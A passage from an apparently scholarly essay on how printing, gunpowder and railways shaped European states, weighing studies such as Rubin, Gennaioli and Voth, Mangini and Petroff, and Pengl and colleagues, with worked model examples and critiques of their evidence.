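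This approach assumes that a printer's death affected religion only through competition. An outbreak of plague could violate that assumption by killing a printer and weakening the city's rulers in the same year. The approach is convincing only if the deaths did not cluster in plague years.

### Schools in some places and palaces in others

The church ordinances changed public institutions as well as worship. Dittmar and Meisenzahl (2020), in *Public Goods Institutions, Human Capital, and Growth*, show that the ordinances set up public schools, expanded poor relief, moved both from the Church to city governments, and introduced checks against the misuse of church money. The schools were meant mainly to train officials to keep the new system running. Popular movements pushed for these laws, often against the wishes of city elites, and only some Protestant cities passed them.

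Dittmar and Meisenzahl counted people from 1420 to 1820 who were notable enough to appear in the standard German biographical dictionary, and used difference-in-differences to compare cities with and without an ordinance. Cities that passed one began to train and attract more notable people, first in administration, teaching and the church, and later in business. This held after controlling for whether a city was Protestant, so the laws seem to have mattered more than the faith.

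Cities with ordinances were also larger by 1800. Because ambitious cities might have been the first to pass such laws, Dittmar and Meisenzahl used outbreaks of plague in the early 1500s as an instrument. Plague weakened the men in charge and increased demand for public services, and the cities it struck were more likely to pass an ordinance. Outbreaks in other periods were not related to later growth in the same way, which suggests that plague affected growth through the new laws rather than directly.

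Princes used the same opportunity differently. When a territory turned Protestant, its ruler could seize the monasteries' property. *Religious Competition and Reallocation* (2018), by Davide Cantoni, Jeremiah Dittmar and Noam Yuchtman, examines what happened to this wealth. According to Dittmar and Meisenzahl's summary of the findings, Protestant princes faced little popular pressure and spent the wealth on palaces and administrative buildings rather than on schools and hospitals. The contrast with the cities resembles that between the two bridge towns. Print helped break the Church's hold in both cities and principalities, but whoever held local power decided what replaced it.

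### Whether print made texts reliable

Elizabeth Eisenstein, in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), made the best-known case that print transformed Europe. She stressed that presses produced many identical copies and preserved texts in a fixed form, whereas scribes introduced new errors each time they copied. Adrian Johns disagreed in *The Nature of the Book* (1998). He argued that early printed books were often pirated and unreliable, and that printers, booksellers and authors had to work for generations to earn readers' trust in print.

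Luther's pamphlets fit Johns's account better. Copyright was weak, and printers in other cities copied the decorated title pages the artist Lucas Cranach designed for Wittenberg books. Many put a false place of printing on the cover, often Wittenberg, because buyers wanted genuine Wittenberg editions. These false covers also make it harder for modern researchers, who rely on them, to work out where a book was printed.

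But print mattered to the Reformation because a press could copy an argument far faster than a scribe could, not because its texts were reliable. Rubin makes this point about Johns's related claim that handwritten copying continued for more than a century after Gutenberg. Pettegree even thinks that the copying of Cranach's designs helped the movement to spread. Eisenstein's argument about fixed texts may be important for the history of science, but the case for print's role in the Reformation does not require it.

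### What princes and emperors contributed

Luther survived partly because of an imperial election. According to Rubin's 2011 draft, the Church did not move against him at first because Pope Leo X wanted to stop Charles from becoming emperor and needed the support of Luther's ruler, Frederick of Saxony. After Charles won, the Church reopened the case, and Frederick staged an abduction to hide Luther from a death sentence. The Ottoman advance into central Europe also gave the pope and the emperor reasons to make concessions to Protestants.

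The Empire's structure also mattered. Fifty of its 65 imperial cities, which answered only to the emperor, accepted the Reformation at least for a time. Elsewhere in the Empire, the ruler usually decided. Cantoni's *Adopting a new religion* studied 119 territories and found that those ruled by bishops and abbots were less likely to turn Protestant, as one would expect, since a bishop who did so risked abolishing his own office. In France, England and Castile, the monarch decided.

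Italy is a counterexample to the claim that the press alone produced the Reformation. Printing spread there almost as early as in Germany, yet Italy remained Catholic. Rubin's main estimates leave out Italy, Spain and England because religion did not vary between cities in those countries. His results therefore apply to places where a city could either become Protestant or remain Catholic, and they do not show that a press could bring about a Reformation under a strong Catholic ruler.

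### Why the Ottomans printed so late

The Ottoman Empire had access to the press but hardly used it to print in its main language for more than two centuries. The usual explanation is that a sultan banned printing in Arabic characters in 1485. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2011), in *Political Legitimacy and Technology Adoption*, note that this edict may never have existed. A writer mentioned it in 1911, and a critic replied five years later that the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin still conclude that some ban must have been in force, because no printed books in Ottoman Turkish survive from the period. This inference is weak because low demand could also explain the absence of books.

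Lack of skill cannot explain the delay, because Jewish immigrants were printing in Hebrew in Istanbul by 1493. Coşgel and colleagues offer a political explanation. In their model a ruler needs legitimacy to collect taxes cheaply, and he buys it from two groups, here religious leaders and the soldiers who collected taxes. If θ is the level of technology, and x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of support he buys from the two groups, his legitimacy L is given by

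ln L = α(γ ln θ + ln x₁) + β(η ln θ + ln x₂).

The weights α and β measure how much each group's support counts. The terms γ and η measure how a new technology changes each group's ability to provide that support, and either can be negative. With x₁ and x₂ held fixed, a one per cent improvement in technology changes legitimacy by αγ + βη per cent. The ruler will accept some loss of legitimacy because better technology also raises output and therefore tax revenue. He blocks the technology only if αγ + βη falls below a negative threshold.

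Suppose a sultan blocks the press when αγ + βη is below −0.2. A sultan who depends heavily on religious leaders might face α = 0.6 and γ = −0.5, because printing would end their control over the spread of knowledge. His soldiers would also lose a little, with β = 0.3 and η = −0.2, because they collect taxes more easily when people believe God approves of the sultan. The sum is −0.36, so he blocks the press. Coşgel and colleagues argue that religious leaders later lost much of their standing and that local notables replaced soldiers as tax collectors. If these changes lower α to 0.2 and raise η to zero, the sum is −0.1 and the sultan allows printing.

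The model plausibly explains why sultans began to permit printing in Ottoman Turkish in 1726, but it explains less about what followed. Printers published only 33 books in the rest of the century. Censors still barred religious subjects, which removed a large part of the likely market, but such a small number suggests that demand was also low.

The Ottoman case supports Lindvall's view that adopting a technology is a political choice, though the Ottoman and Holy Roman Empires differed in too many other ways for a clean comparison. German authorities began to restrict religious printing only after they had seen its danger in the Reformation, when presses were already widespread.

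### The four tests and the lag

Most large cities had a press well before 1517, so the timing clearly fits printing as a trigger of the Reformation. The case is less clear-cut when set against rival explanations, because the imperial election, Ottoman pressure and plague all weakened the authorities in the same years. These events help to explain why nobody crushed the Reformation, but not why the same arguments reached dozens of cities within months. Print remains the best explanation for that rapid spread.

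Places with more printing did change more, if the estimates by Rubin and by Dittmar and Seabold are right at least in direction. The evidence is clearest that places had real alternatives, since Cologne and Nuremberg were both leading German printing centres, yet Cologne stayed Catholic while Nuremberg accepted the Reformation. The choices also lasted. In Rubin's 2011 draft, the early spread of presses still predicts where Protestants lived in the Prussian census of 1816. Rulers who enforced their own religion for generations could explain part of this persistence, acting as a constant cause.

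The evidence as a whole supports treating print as a trigger of a critical juncture in the cities and territories of the Empire. Print was a permissive condition that worked in combination with weak central authority.

The lag depends on which treaty counts as the settlement and on when printing came into wide use. Presses were common across western Europe by 1480, but the city records are best for 1500.

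| Wide use | Years to the Peace of Augsburg (1555) | Years to the Peace of Westphalia (1648) |
|---|---|---|
| 1480 | 75 | 168 |
| 1500 | 55 | 148 |

Augsburg held for 63 years, but Calvinists never accepted their exclusion, and Catholics and Protestants kept disputing who owned church land. Westphalia fits the definition of a settlement better because the main contenders stopped trying to overturn the religious division of the Empire. But the 93 years between the treaties also brought dynastic rivalries and a steep rise in the cost of war, which had separate causes. The 55 years to Augsburg are therefore the better estimate of how long politics took to adjust to the press itself, while the religious conflict took 148 years to end, at Westphalia.

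## Gunpowder warfare and the territorial state

The religious wars that followed Luther cost far more than earlier European wars, and many historians attribute much of the increase to gunpowder. They also argue that new weapons drove the rise of the territorial state, a claim known as the military revolution thesis. In 1450, kings shared control of Europe with self-governing cities, bishops, nobles and leagues of towns, and many of these raised their own troops. By 1800, much of the continent belonged to territorial states, whose central governments collected taxes throughout their lands and kept permanent armies.

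### From Roberts to Parker

Michael Roberts, a historian of Sweden, proposed the thesis of a military revolution in a 1955 lecture. He dated the revolution to the century after 1560, and his account began with infantry tactics. Dutch and Swedish commanders arranged their musketeers in thin lines so that one rank could fire while others reloaded. This worked only with well-drilled men, and a ruler who had paid to train them had good reason to keep them through the winter. Armies became permanent and much larger, and rulers needed more taxes and officials to support them.

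Geoffrey Parker later kept most of this account but extended it to the years from 1500 to 1800 and gave fortifications the main role. According to *Fortification, Part IV* (2021), on the military history blog ACOUP, medieval builders made walls high rather than thick because they worried mainly about attackers climbing over them. Cannon made such walls almost useless. Gennaioli and Voth write in *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (2015) that fortresses that had once held out for a year could now fall within hours.

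By about 1525 Italian engineers had settled on a defence against cannon, the *trace italienne*. Its walls were low, thick and backed with earth to absorb cannon fire, and angled bastions jutted out from them so that the defenders' guns could cover every approach. Besiegers had to go back to starving towns out, which took large armies and a long time.

The new walls were extremely expensive. According to a Rebus Community textbook, the Papal States planned eighteen such fortresses around Rome but dropped the plan on learning that a single one would cost 44,000 ducats. All eighteen would have taken more than two thirds of the annual income of Venice, one of the richest states in Italy. Gunpowder also led governments to manage supplies. *Strategic materials and state capacity in Renaissance Italy* (Ansani, 2025) describes how fifteenth-century Rome combined state control with private business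 to secure saltpetre, gunpowder's scarcest ingredient.

Between 1550 and 1780, England's army and navy grew from 66,000 men to 188,000, and Austria's forces from 9,000 to 253,000. Gennaioli and Voth report that military costs regularly made up 80 per cent or more of government spending.

In this thesis, as in White's argument about the stirrup, a weapon changes armies, which changes what they cost, and the change in cost changes institutions. The thesis is much easier to test than White's argument because tax records and maps of borders survive.

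### When money decides wars

Constant warfare alone cannot explain the rise of strong states. Medieval Europeans fought constantly without building them, and after 1500 war seems to have strengthened some states while Poland ceased to exist as a state. Gennaioli and Voth try to explain both facts with a model of two rulers who may go to war.

Each ruler first decides how far to centralize taxation, which means crushing or buying off the local nobles who keep the taxes for themselves. He starts with the districts that resist least, so each further district costs more to centralize than the last. Centralizing also costs more in a divided country than in a cohesive one. If war breaks out, both rulers spend their current revenue on fighting, and the winner takes the future revenue of both states.

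The threat of war therefore gives a ruler reasons both for and against raising more revenue. More revenue improves his chance of taking his rival's revenue, but he may lose everything he has built up, and the fighting consumes money he could have enjoyed in peace. The balance depends on how strongly money affects the chance of victory. Gennaioli and Voth call this sensitivity λ and treat the military revolution as a rise in it.

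In the simplest version, both armies use money equally well, and a state's chance of winning is one half plus λ times its revenue advantage. If θ is the probability of war and c measures the cost of centralizing, the ruler's best choice of revenue is

R = (1 − ¾θ) / (c − λθ).

Without the threat of war, this is 1/c. Suppose the probability of war is 0.4, λ is 0.8, and c is 1 in the cohesive state and 1.2 in the divided one. The cohesive state then raises 0.7/0.68, or 1.03, and the divided state raises 0.7/0.88, or 0.80. Revenues in the table are multiplied by 100.

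| How much money matters (λ) | Cohesive state's revenue | Divided state's revenue | Cohesive state's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat of war | 100 | 83 | |
| 0.5 | 88 | 70 | 59% |
| 0.8 | 103 | 80 | 69% |
| 1.0 | 117 | 88 | 79% |

When money matters little in war, the threat of war makes both states build less than they would in peace, because even the richer one has a good chance of losing what it builds. When the importance of money rises to 0.8, the cohesive state builds more than in peace, while the divided one still builds less. At 1.0, both build more than in peace, and the cohesive state raises a third more than its rival, up from a fifth more in peace.

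The divided state in this example falls behind its enemy but does not cut its revenue. Gennaioli and Voth show that a divided state may cut its revenue as λ rises if it also gets much less military strength than its enemy for the same spending, because the enemy would probably capture any extra revenue its ruler raised.

An important assumption in the model is that the nobles act separately and resist the crown just as hard when an invader approaches. If a common enemy made them cooperate, war could help a divided state centralize.

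### Evidence from battles and taxes

Gennaioli and Voth collected 374 European battles from 1500 to 1800 and compared the tax revenues of the two sides. Before 1650, the side with more revenue won less than half the time, and a larger revenue advantage did not improve its chances. After 1650, it consistently won more often than its opponent.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the statistical tests use at most 257 of the battles, only 38 of them from before 1650. The estimated effect of revenue is about 40 per cent larger in the later period, but it is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and there are too few early battles to establish that the effect changed. The 1650 date also fits Parker's argument poorly, since engineers had perfected the new walls more than a century earlier. It fits better with Roberts's account of permanent armies and with the professional navies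 that states built up after 1650.

The divergence is much clearer in the tax records. Gennaioli and Voth measure tax pressure as annual tax per person divided by the daily urban wage. Between 1500 and the 1780s, it rose from 1.5 to 15.5 days' wages in England and fell from 1.7 to 1.5 in the Ottoman Empire. Poland's total revenue was half of England's in 1500 and a twentieth in 1780.

Tax pressure was also more likely to fall in divided states. Gennaioli and Voth rated states as divided if they covered a large area, contained many ethnic or language groups, or had absorbed many earlier states. Before 1650, tax pressure fell in about one in eight of the fifty-year periods recorded for divided states and in none of those for cohesive states. After 1650, it fell in a third of the periods for divided states and an eighth of those for cohesive states.

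These patterns fit the model, but they rest on only 53 observations, and Gennaioli and Voth say they are not trying to identify a causal effect. Growing trade could partly explain the patterns, because it gave cohesive states more to tax. In the model, too, a more productive market economy makes centralizing cheaper.

### Why cities merged instead of forming alliances

Mangini and Petroff (2022), in *Conflict Technology as a Catalyst of State Formation*, argue that alliances between cities to share the cost of the new walls usually failed because strong walls around cities near a border also protected the cities behind them. The inland cities could benefit without paying, or spend the money on walls of their own. Sharing the cost might have let cities that couldn't afford the walls alone keep their independence. A central government could instead tax the inland cities to build walls at the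 border.

A city on its own could struggle to pay for both walls and soldiers. When Florence threatened Siena in 1553, Siena finished its new walls before the enemy arrived, but it had too little money left to hire enough soldiers to defend them and soon surrendered. Allies could also be unreliable. The Dutch city of Delft stopped its rival The Hague from building walls, and when Spanish troops approached, Delft proposed burning The Hague down because it had no defences.

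But the Dutch Republic was a union of largely self-governing provinces, and it became one of the strongest powers in Europe. Mangini and Petroff also cite the Hanseatic League, a confederation of trading cities that won territory in a war with Denmark, then gave it up because its members could not agree on who should pay to defend it. That war took place in the late 1300s, before cannon threatened most city walls. Leagues were evidently already fragile, and gunpowder at most made their weakness more dangerous.

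For a broader test, Mangini and Petroff used a map of 6,378 fortified cities in central Europe. Cities that built walls after 1450 tended to be closer to a border than those that had built earlier, and cities with full bastions, the most expensive type of wall, tended to be closest. They also divided the map into squares and measured how much border disappeared from each as states absorbed their neighbours. Squares that gained artillery-proof walls lost more border than the others, but only after 1600. Mangini and Petroff attribute this timing to the Thirty Years War, the first time that nearly every city in their sample faced a threat of conflict.

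This timing leaves the direction of causation uncertain. In France, Louis XIV's engineer Vauban fortified the eastern border under a central plan, so the strong state came before those walls. The map also omits the British Isles, western France and nearly all of Italy, where the new design originated.

Another of their tests has a more basic problem, because the result as they describe it contradicts their claim. Mangini and Petroff expected distance from limestone, the main building material, to matter less after 1450, because states could pay to transport it. They report that distance reduced building before 1450 and that the additional effect after 1450 was also negative, which would mean distance mattered more. The description may contain a slip. The paper has apparently not appeared in a journal, since Petroff, in *Historical Political Economy*, still lists it as a draft beside articles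 from April 2026.

### The survival of small states

Abramson (2017), in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, recorded every European state from 1100 to 1790 and found that the typical state stayed small throughout the military revolution, and that small states were more likely to survive than large ones. This is evidence against the view that gunpowder favoured large states, which implies that small ones should have disappeared.

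Abramson's explanation is that money could buy soldiers and guns, and small states often had plenty of it. In the fifteenth century, Venice collected 60 per cent more revenue than France. He argues that rich towns could defend their independence against kings, so large states formed mainly where towns were weak. To test this, he used random variations in climate as an instrumental variable for the growth of towns and found that urban growth caused political fragmentation.

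Mangini and Petroff accept part of this but reply that the richest cities could pay for the new walls themselves and so stayed independent longer. That is plausible, and it is consistent with Abramson's view that wealth mattered more than size.

*War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct reply. It matches Abramson's border data with records of 346 wars between states. Cederman and colleagues object that counting states gives a tiny abbey the same weight as France. Suppose one state holds half of a region and fifty others hold 1 per cent each. If the large state conquers twenty of the small ones, it holds 70 per cent of the region, but the typical state still holds 1 per cent.

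Cederman and colleagues calculated the chance that two random points in Europe lay in the same state. It rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790, while the number of states fell only from 263 to 215. Large states gained far more land in wartime than in peace. Small states were more likely than large ones to disappear during wars but less likely to in peacetime, when dynastic unions could absorb a large state without a fight.

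Their evidence on losses is weaker. Past defeats predict further losses in their comparisons of pairs of states, but not in their analysis of each state's total losses. States could also grow without war. Between 1490 and the French Revolution, France gained slightly more land peacefully than by fighting.

Many small states survived, while a few great powers gained much more territory, largely through war. But Cederman and colleagues test the effect of war, not of gunpowder, so their results would look the same if rulers had conquered their neighbours for reasons unrelated to gunpowder.

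### Europe overseas and gunpowder in China

Parker also used the military revolution to explain how Europeans conquered so much of the rest of the world. J. C. Sharman rejects this in *Empires of the Weak* (2019). He points out that the Europeans who went overseas before the late eighteenth century rarely brought the large drilled armies that fought at home. They came in small, often private expeditions and relied on local allies. In Asia they usually deferred to stronger rulers on land, and in the Americas disease caused much of the destruction.

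Hoffman (2015), in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, argues the opposite, that constant military competition among European rulers made conquest possible. Sharman's objection seems strong for the first centuries of expansion, but it concerns conquest rather than the growth of taxation and central government within Europe, so the use of small forces in India is weak evidence about whether large armies changed France.

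China is a harder case for the thesis. Tonio Andrade, in *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), shows that the Chinese invented gunpowder, used it in war long before Europeans did, and equipped large armies with guns in the fourteenth century. China already had a central government with a professional bureaucracy, so it did not need gunpowder warfare to produce one. Andrade also suggests that Chinese gunners had little reason to develop cannon that could knock down city walls, because the walls were very thick and filled with packed earth.

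Andrade's account suggests that gunpowder threatened existing institutions mainly where walls were thin and many rival governments depended on them. Both antecedent conditions were present in Europe. He thinks China kept pace with European weapons while it fought frequent wars, then fell behind during a long peace after the mid-eighteenth century. This supports Hoffman's emphasis on competition, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that gunpowder leads to a particular kind of state.

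### Whether a juncture can last for centuries

Even if the thesis is right, the change may have been too slow to count as a critical juncture. Peifer, in *Transfer of Military and Naval Technology 1325–1650*, calls it "more evolutionary than revolutionary", though he agrees that it affected the nature of the state.

If the window was open from 1450 to 1650 and we measure the outcome in 1815, Capoccia and Kelemen's measure of leverage over time is ln(165/200), or about −0.2, compared with 3.4 for the bridge town. Counting the legacy up to the present raises it only to about 0.6. A longer legacy would not solve the main problem, which is that the pressure on small and divided states built up gradually, as in the tipping points that Capoccia and Kelemen do not count as critical junctures.

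Some countries did have brief periods in which a few decisions mattered a great deal. After seizing Silesia from Austria in 1740, Prussia replaced private tax collectors there with salaried officials, suppressed the regional assembly and more than doubled the province's tax revenue.

Poland's parliament of nobles required unanimity, which blocked attempts to strengthen the state for generations. In 1791 reformers passed a constitution that abolished this rule, but Russia invaded the next year, and by 1795 Poland's neighbours had divided up the whole country. Poland is a good example of a near miss because the reformers had a real alternative and briefly adopted it.

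Evidence from a later period also suggests that one war can change a country's path. Cambridge Blog's *Beyond Colonialism* (2025) reports that Latin American countries that lost wars had followed similar paths to the others before, but had lower state capacity for more than two decades afterward. This legacy is short, but it shows how a clear break can appear within a long history of warfare.

In these shorter episodes, however, the immediate trigger was a particular war or political crisis. Prussian and Polish leaders had lived with gunpowder all their lives. Gunpowder helped make a weak treasury dangerous, but it does not explain why Prussia acted in 1740 or why the Poles voted for reform in 1791. It seems best to treat it as a long-term pressure that raised the stakes of several junctures rather than as a trigger.

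### Applying the tests

Siege cannon were in wide use by about 1450, before most of the political change, so the order of events is consistent with gunpowder being a cause. But Mangini and Petroff find no link between walls and mergers until after 1600, and Gennaioli and Voth find no clear advantage for richer states until after 1650. With delays this long, the changes could have had many other causes.

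Trade, dynastic marriage and the religious wars are strong rival explanations, since they all changed the political map in the same centuries. Abramson's results on towns also suggest that economic growth mattered at least as much as weapons. Rival explanations are harder to rule out for gunpowder than for printing, because no single feature of the change points to cannon as clearly as the rapid spread of Luther's arguments points to the press.

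Comparing places gives mixed results. Mangini and Petroff find that map squares with a cannon maker were 20 to 30 percentage points more likely to have artillery-proof walls, though this may be because rich towns could afford both. On a larger scale, the comparison goes against the thesis. The Ottomans used some of the largest cannon in the world to take Constantinople in 1453, yet their tax pressure did not rise over the next three centuries. How divided a state was explains more than its weapons do.

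Leagues and independent cities were among the real alternatives to the territorial state, and some lasted for centuries. The territorial state eventually replaced most of them and has endured. That legacy is clear, but it came from many separate decisions, none of which determined the outcome for Europe on its own.

The lag between the spread of gunpowder weapons and the political settlement that followed is hard to date. Siege cannon were in wide use by about 1450, and the Peace of Westphalia came about 200 years later, in 1648, but hundreds of small states outlived that treaty. If the settlement came only when the Congress of Vienna confirmed a much simpler map of Germany in 1815, the lag was about 365 years. A lag of about 200 years is therefore the minimum, and causes other than gunpowder account for part of that time.

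## Railways, the telegraph and the nineteenth-century state

The rulers who redrew the map of Europe in 1815 relied on horses to carry people and messages across their large territories. Stagecoaches covered about 13 kilometres an hour, and the 500-kilometre journey from Vienna to Trieste, the Austrian Empire's main port, took at least five days. A courier who changed horses regularly needed two days. Lindvall uses this route to show how much faster travel and communication became during the nineteenth century. The railway from Vienna reached Trieste in 1857, and by 1892 a passenger could make the journey in a little over thirteen hours. The electric telegraph, which Austria introduced around 1850, delivered a message in hours or even minutes.

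Lindvall thinks this speed explains why European governments began to fight local authorities for control of schools only in the second half of the century. Before then, no ministry could have run village schools from the capital. The timing fits, but many other things changed in the same decades. Better evidence comes from records of where officials went and what happened when they could get there faster.

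### School inspectors in Sweden

From 1842 Swedish law required every parish to have a school, but many parishes resented the cost. Some saved money by hiring a teacher who moved from place to place instead of building a permanent school. In 1861 parliament decided to appoint national inspectors, who pressed for permanent schools and for more history and geography alongside the catechism. The inspectors could not give orders, so they relied mainly on embarrassing districts in their annual reports, which they could do only by visiting them. One inspector spent 262 days away from home in 1862, often in a horse-drawn carriage on bad roads.

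In 2022 Cermeño, Enflo and Lindvall compared 170 church districts as they stood in 1868, when the railway network was far from complete. Where both the district and the inspector's home district had a station, the share of children in permanent schools was about 17 percentage points higher. The link remained after they adjusted for wealth, towns and the old postal routes.

A station made little difference to a district if the inspector lived off the network, or lived within 30 kilometres and could easily ride over. Districts with a planned but unbuilt line had no clear advantage. Districts with stations may have been more modern in other ways, but these results are hard to explain unless railways helped inspectors reach them. The evidence that railways changed what children learned is weaker. All the figures come from a single year, so they cannot show whether a district changed after its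 station opened.

Local people could use new technology too. One station master's son remembered that as soon as the inspector left the station, his father would run to the telephone to warn the schools.

### Federal offices in the United States

Washington found it even harder to supervise distant officials. In the early nineteenth century, inspectors typically visited a remote land office only once a year, which left plenty of time for fraud. Department heads therefore hired men they trusted, often through friends or the party, which limited how many they could hire.

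In 1851 the Treasury appointed eight travelling appraisers to inspect customs offices. *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem* (Mastrorocco and Teso, 2026) calculates that in the median district an appraiser needed about 148 hours of non-stop travel to visit every office and report back. The railways of 1890 would have cut such times by about half.

Mastrorocco and Teso used federal staff lists from 1817 to 1905 to test whether offices spread to counties as their travel time to Washington fell. A new railway also makes a county richer and gives the government more to tax there, so they compared counties with similar gains in local track and market access. Track built elsewhere had shortened these counties' journeys to Washington by different amounts. Faster travel to other large cities had no effect on the number of federal offices, which suggests that offices spread because of faster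 travel to the capital in particular.

They estimate that if travel times had not changed during the century, the share of counties with a federal office would have been 7.3 percentage points lower in 1860 and 14.5 points lower in 1900, when roughly 46 per cent of counties would have had one instead of 60. These counts exclude the army and the post office, so a county counted as having no federal office might still have had a postmaster.

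The effect was strongest for jobs in which dishonesty was hard to detect, and tax bureaus accounted for much of it. In counties closer to Washington by rail, officials also kept their jobs longer, and colleagues were less likely to share a surname, a sign that family ties counted for less in hiring. Mastrorocco and Teso accept that faster communication may have let Washington help local officials with difficult problems as well as catch corrupt ones.

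Kellogg Insight's *How the Railroad Laid the Tracks for Modern Government* (2024) reports that the federal government added 235 jobs a year between 1817 and 1859 but more than 3,000 a year in the 1880s. The Civil War, rather than the railways, probably accounts for a large part of this increase, because it shifted power to Washington and left debts that required new taxes. However, the war does not easily explain why offices spread faster to the counties from which the journey to Washington had shortened most.

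### Armies of millions

Railways also raised the number of soldiers a government could keep in the field. Earlier armies fed themselves largely from the land they crossed, and a very large one that stayed in one place would soon starve. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) collected figures on the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They find that wartime armies were on average about two million men larger after 1859, when France became the first country to make major use of railways in a war. They find no general jump in army size after 1789, although scholars often date the mass army to the French Revolution, when the government called on the whole nation to fight.

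Even in France, the Revolution enlarged the army less than is commonly thought. The army of 1794 was twice as large as that of 1747, while the army of 1918 was 6.6 times as large as Napoleon's in 1812.

Many things changed after 1859, so Onorato and colleagues also examined how much railway track each country had. Every additional thousand kilometres was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime, and most of the increase after 1859 disappeared once they controlled for track length. In a wider sample of 60 countries since 1816, each additional thousand kilometres was associated with only 7,000 to 11,000 more soldiers.

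Governments might have built more railways because they wanted large armies. Onorato and colleagues reply that governments expecting war usually took control of existing railways and, with a few exceptions, did not build more track. They also compare Britain's army with its navy, which did not depend on trains. Between 1813 and 1917 the navy grew by a little over 150 per cent and the army by more than 1,200 per cent. This comparison is less convincing because the First World War would have required far more soldiers than sailors in any case.

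Nationalism may still have mattered in combination with railways. Onorato and colleagues use literacy as a rough measure of nationalism and find that it was associated with larger armies only in countries with extensive rail networks. Before 1850, huge numbers of patriotic citizens may have been willing to serve, but states could not have fed them.

The two-million figure describes the world wars much better than the wars of the mid-nineteenth century. Great powers at war in the nineteenth century had an average of 1.7 per cent of their people under arms, about the same as in the seventeenth. The average doubled only in the twentieth century. Mass armies therefore came after Italy and Germany had unified and cannot explain their unification. They affected politics later, partly because universal conscription became an argument for granting the vote.

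### When railways helped separatists

While Sweden's inspectors dealt with parishes that objected to a school policy, many other European governments ruled large minorities who might not want to belong to the state. *The train wrecks of modernization* (Pengl, Muller-Crepon and colleagues, 2025) finds that the first railway made separatism more likely in these minorities' regions.

One study mapped where each minority lived in Europe, excluding the British Isles, and recorded when a railway first reached each area. It used difference-in-differences to estimate the railway's effect on three kinds of event between 1816 and 1945: the first organized demand for autonomy or independence, the outbreak of a separatist war, and secession.

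In an average year, about 1.1 per cent of minority areas experienced one of these events. An area's first railway raised the risk by about 1.5 percentage points, or by slightly more than 2 points under a method better suited to railways that arrived at different times. The increase began immediately and, if it shrank at all, did so only after about fifty years.

Governments may have built railways where they already expected trouble. Pengl and colleagues therefore simulated the network each state would have built if it had wanted only to connect as many people as possible, and used this as an instrumental variable. This gave a similar result. Separatist demands and wars account for most of the effect. The evidence on successful secession is weaker, and with the simpler of their two main methods the estimated effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

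A railway in a minority region makes it easier for the government to send soldiers, teachers and tax collectors from the capital. It also connects the region's own towns, which makes it easier for opponents of the government to organize. Pengl and colleagues estimated these effects separately. A one-standard-deviation improvement in the connection to the capital lowered the yearly risk of separatism by 0.79 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation improvement in connections within the region raised it by 0.34 points. Access to national markets made no clear difference.

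If these effects simply add up, a main line that improved both kinds of connection by one standard deviation would reduce the risk by 0.45 points. A local network that improved internal connections by the same amount but the link to the capital by only a quarter as much would raise the risk by about 0.14 points. These estimates are less certain than the result for the first railway because they rest on stronger assumptions about what else was changing.

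Both effects occurred in Russian Poland. In 1863 the tsar's government used the new line from St Petersburg to Warsaw to send troops who crushed a Polish revolt. Over time, rail connections to the Polish lands also made it easier to organize for separatists, some of whom were railway workers.

Antecedent conditions help explain which effect prevailed. Railways increased separatism mainly among large minorities and in poor states that raised little tax, many of them parts of the Russian and Ottoman empires or their successors. A large group could more plausibly expect to survive as an independent country, and a poor government had fewer schools and jobs to offer in return for loyalty. Railways reduced separatism among very small minorities. It mattered little how different a minority's language was from its rulers'.

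Gennaioli and Voth found a similar division in the age of gunpowder, when tax pressure fell more often in divided states than in cohesive ones. Railways also affected politics on two timescales. A local elite that felt threatened could start organizing as soon as the line opened, while schools and military service took a generation or more to change how people saw themselves. In France, often treated as the model of successful nation-building, that change took about a century after the Revolution.

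Even in Sweden, railways helped people who wanted to change government policy. In *Trains of thought*, Melander (2019) studied trade unions, left-wing parties, temperance societies and independent churches, many of which pressed for democracy. By 1910, about 700,000 of Sweden's 5.5 million people belonged to such a group. Well-connected towns were more likely to have a local branch, and membership there grew faster. Passenger traffic explained the spread, not freight, so the movements seem to have grown because speakers and organizers could travel rather than because railways stimulated trade. The Swedish state was strong enough to send out inspectors and absorb these movements without breaking up.

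### The wars of 1859 to 1871

Between 1859 and 1871 Italy and Germany each became a single state, and the United States defeated the secession of its southern states. All three had built railways in the preceding decades, and armies used them in each struggle. France sent troops by rail to fight Austria in Italy in 1859, and railways were crucial in the American Civil War. After France lost to Prussia in 1871, French observers blamed the defeat on Prussia's superior railways, which had let it mobilize more men more quickly.

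In Italy, however, the decisive step was an alliance with France, negotiated by Camillo Cavour, prime minister of the north-western kingdom of Piedmont. Piedmont could not have driven Austria out of Lombardy in 1859 without the French army. The next year Giuseppe Garibaldi sailed to Sicily, which did not yet have a railway, with about a thousand volunteers and went on to conquer the south. Italy took Rome in 1870, after France had withdrawn its garrison to fight Prussia.

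Germany nearly unified in 1849, when an elected parliament in Frankfurt offered the Prussian king the crown of a united Germany and he refused it. Railways already linked many German cities, and although the network grew a great deal over the next twenty years, his refusal had nothing to do with transport. Unification came after Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and the southern German states joined Prussia in the war against France. Railways probably made Prussia's victories faster, but its chief minister, Otto von Bismarck, chose the wars and kept his opponents isolated.

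The American Civil War began over slavery and secession. The North had far more track than the South, which helped it move and supply its armies, but railways did not inherently favour union, since the same lines could have served an independent Confederacy if the South had won.

Austria is the best evidence against the idea that railways consolidated states. It extended its lines into Italy partly to move troops there, and it finished the route to Trieste in 1857. But it lost Lombardy in 1859, then Venetia and its place in German politics in 1866, and in 1867 it had to give Hungary its own government. Pengl and colleagues find that railways encouraged separatism among large minorities like Austria's.

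War and diplomacy determined which states formed, and railways mattered more once the new borders existed. Pengl and colleagues note that railways helped to integrate the formerly separate parts of Germany and Italy, though inefficiently in Italy. Railways are best seen as a permissive condition for governing a large state closely.

### Evidence on the telegraph

Schwantes (2019) argues in *The Train and the Telegraph* that American railway managers and telegraph promoters distrusted each other for decades. War, safety regulation and financial need gradually led them to cooperate. The telegraph's effects therefore need separate evidence, though historians often treat it as part of the railway. There is much less evidence on the telegraph than on railways.

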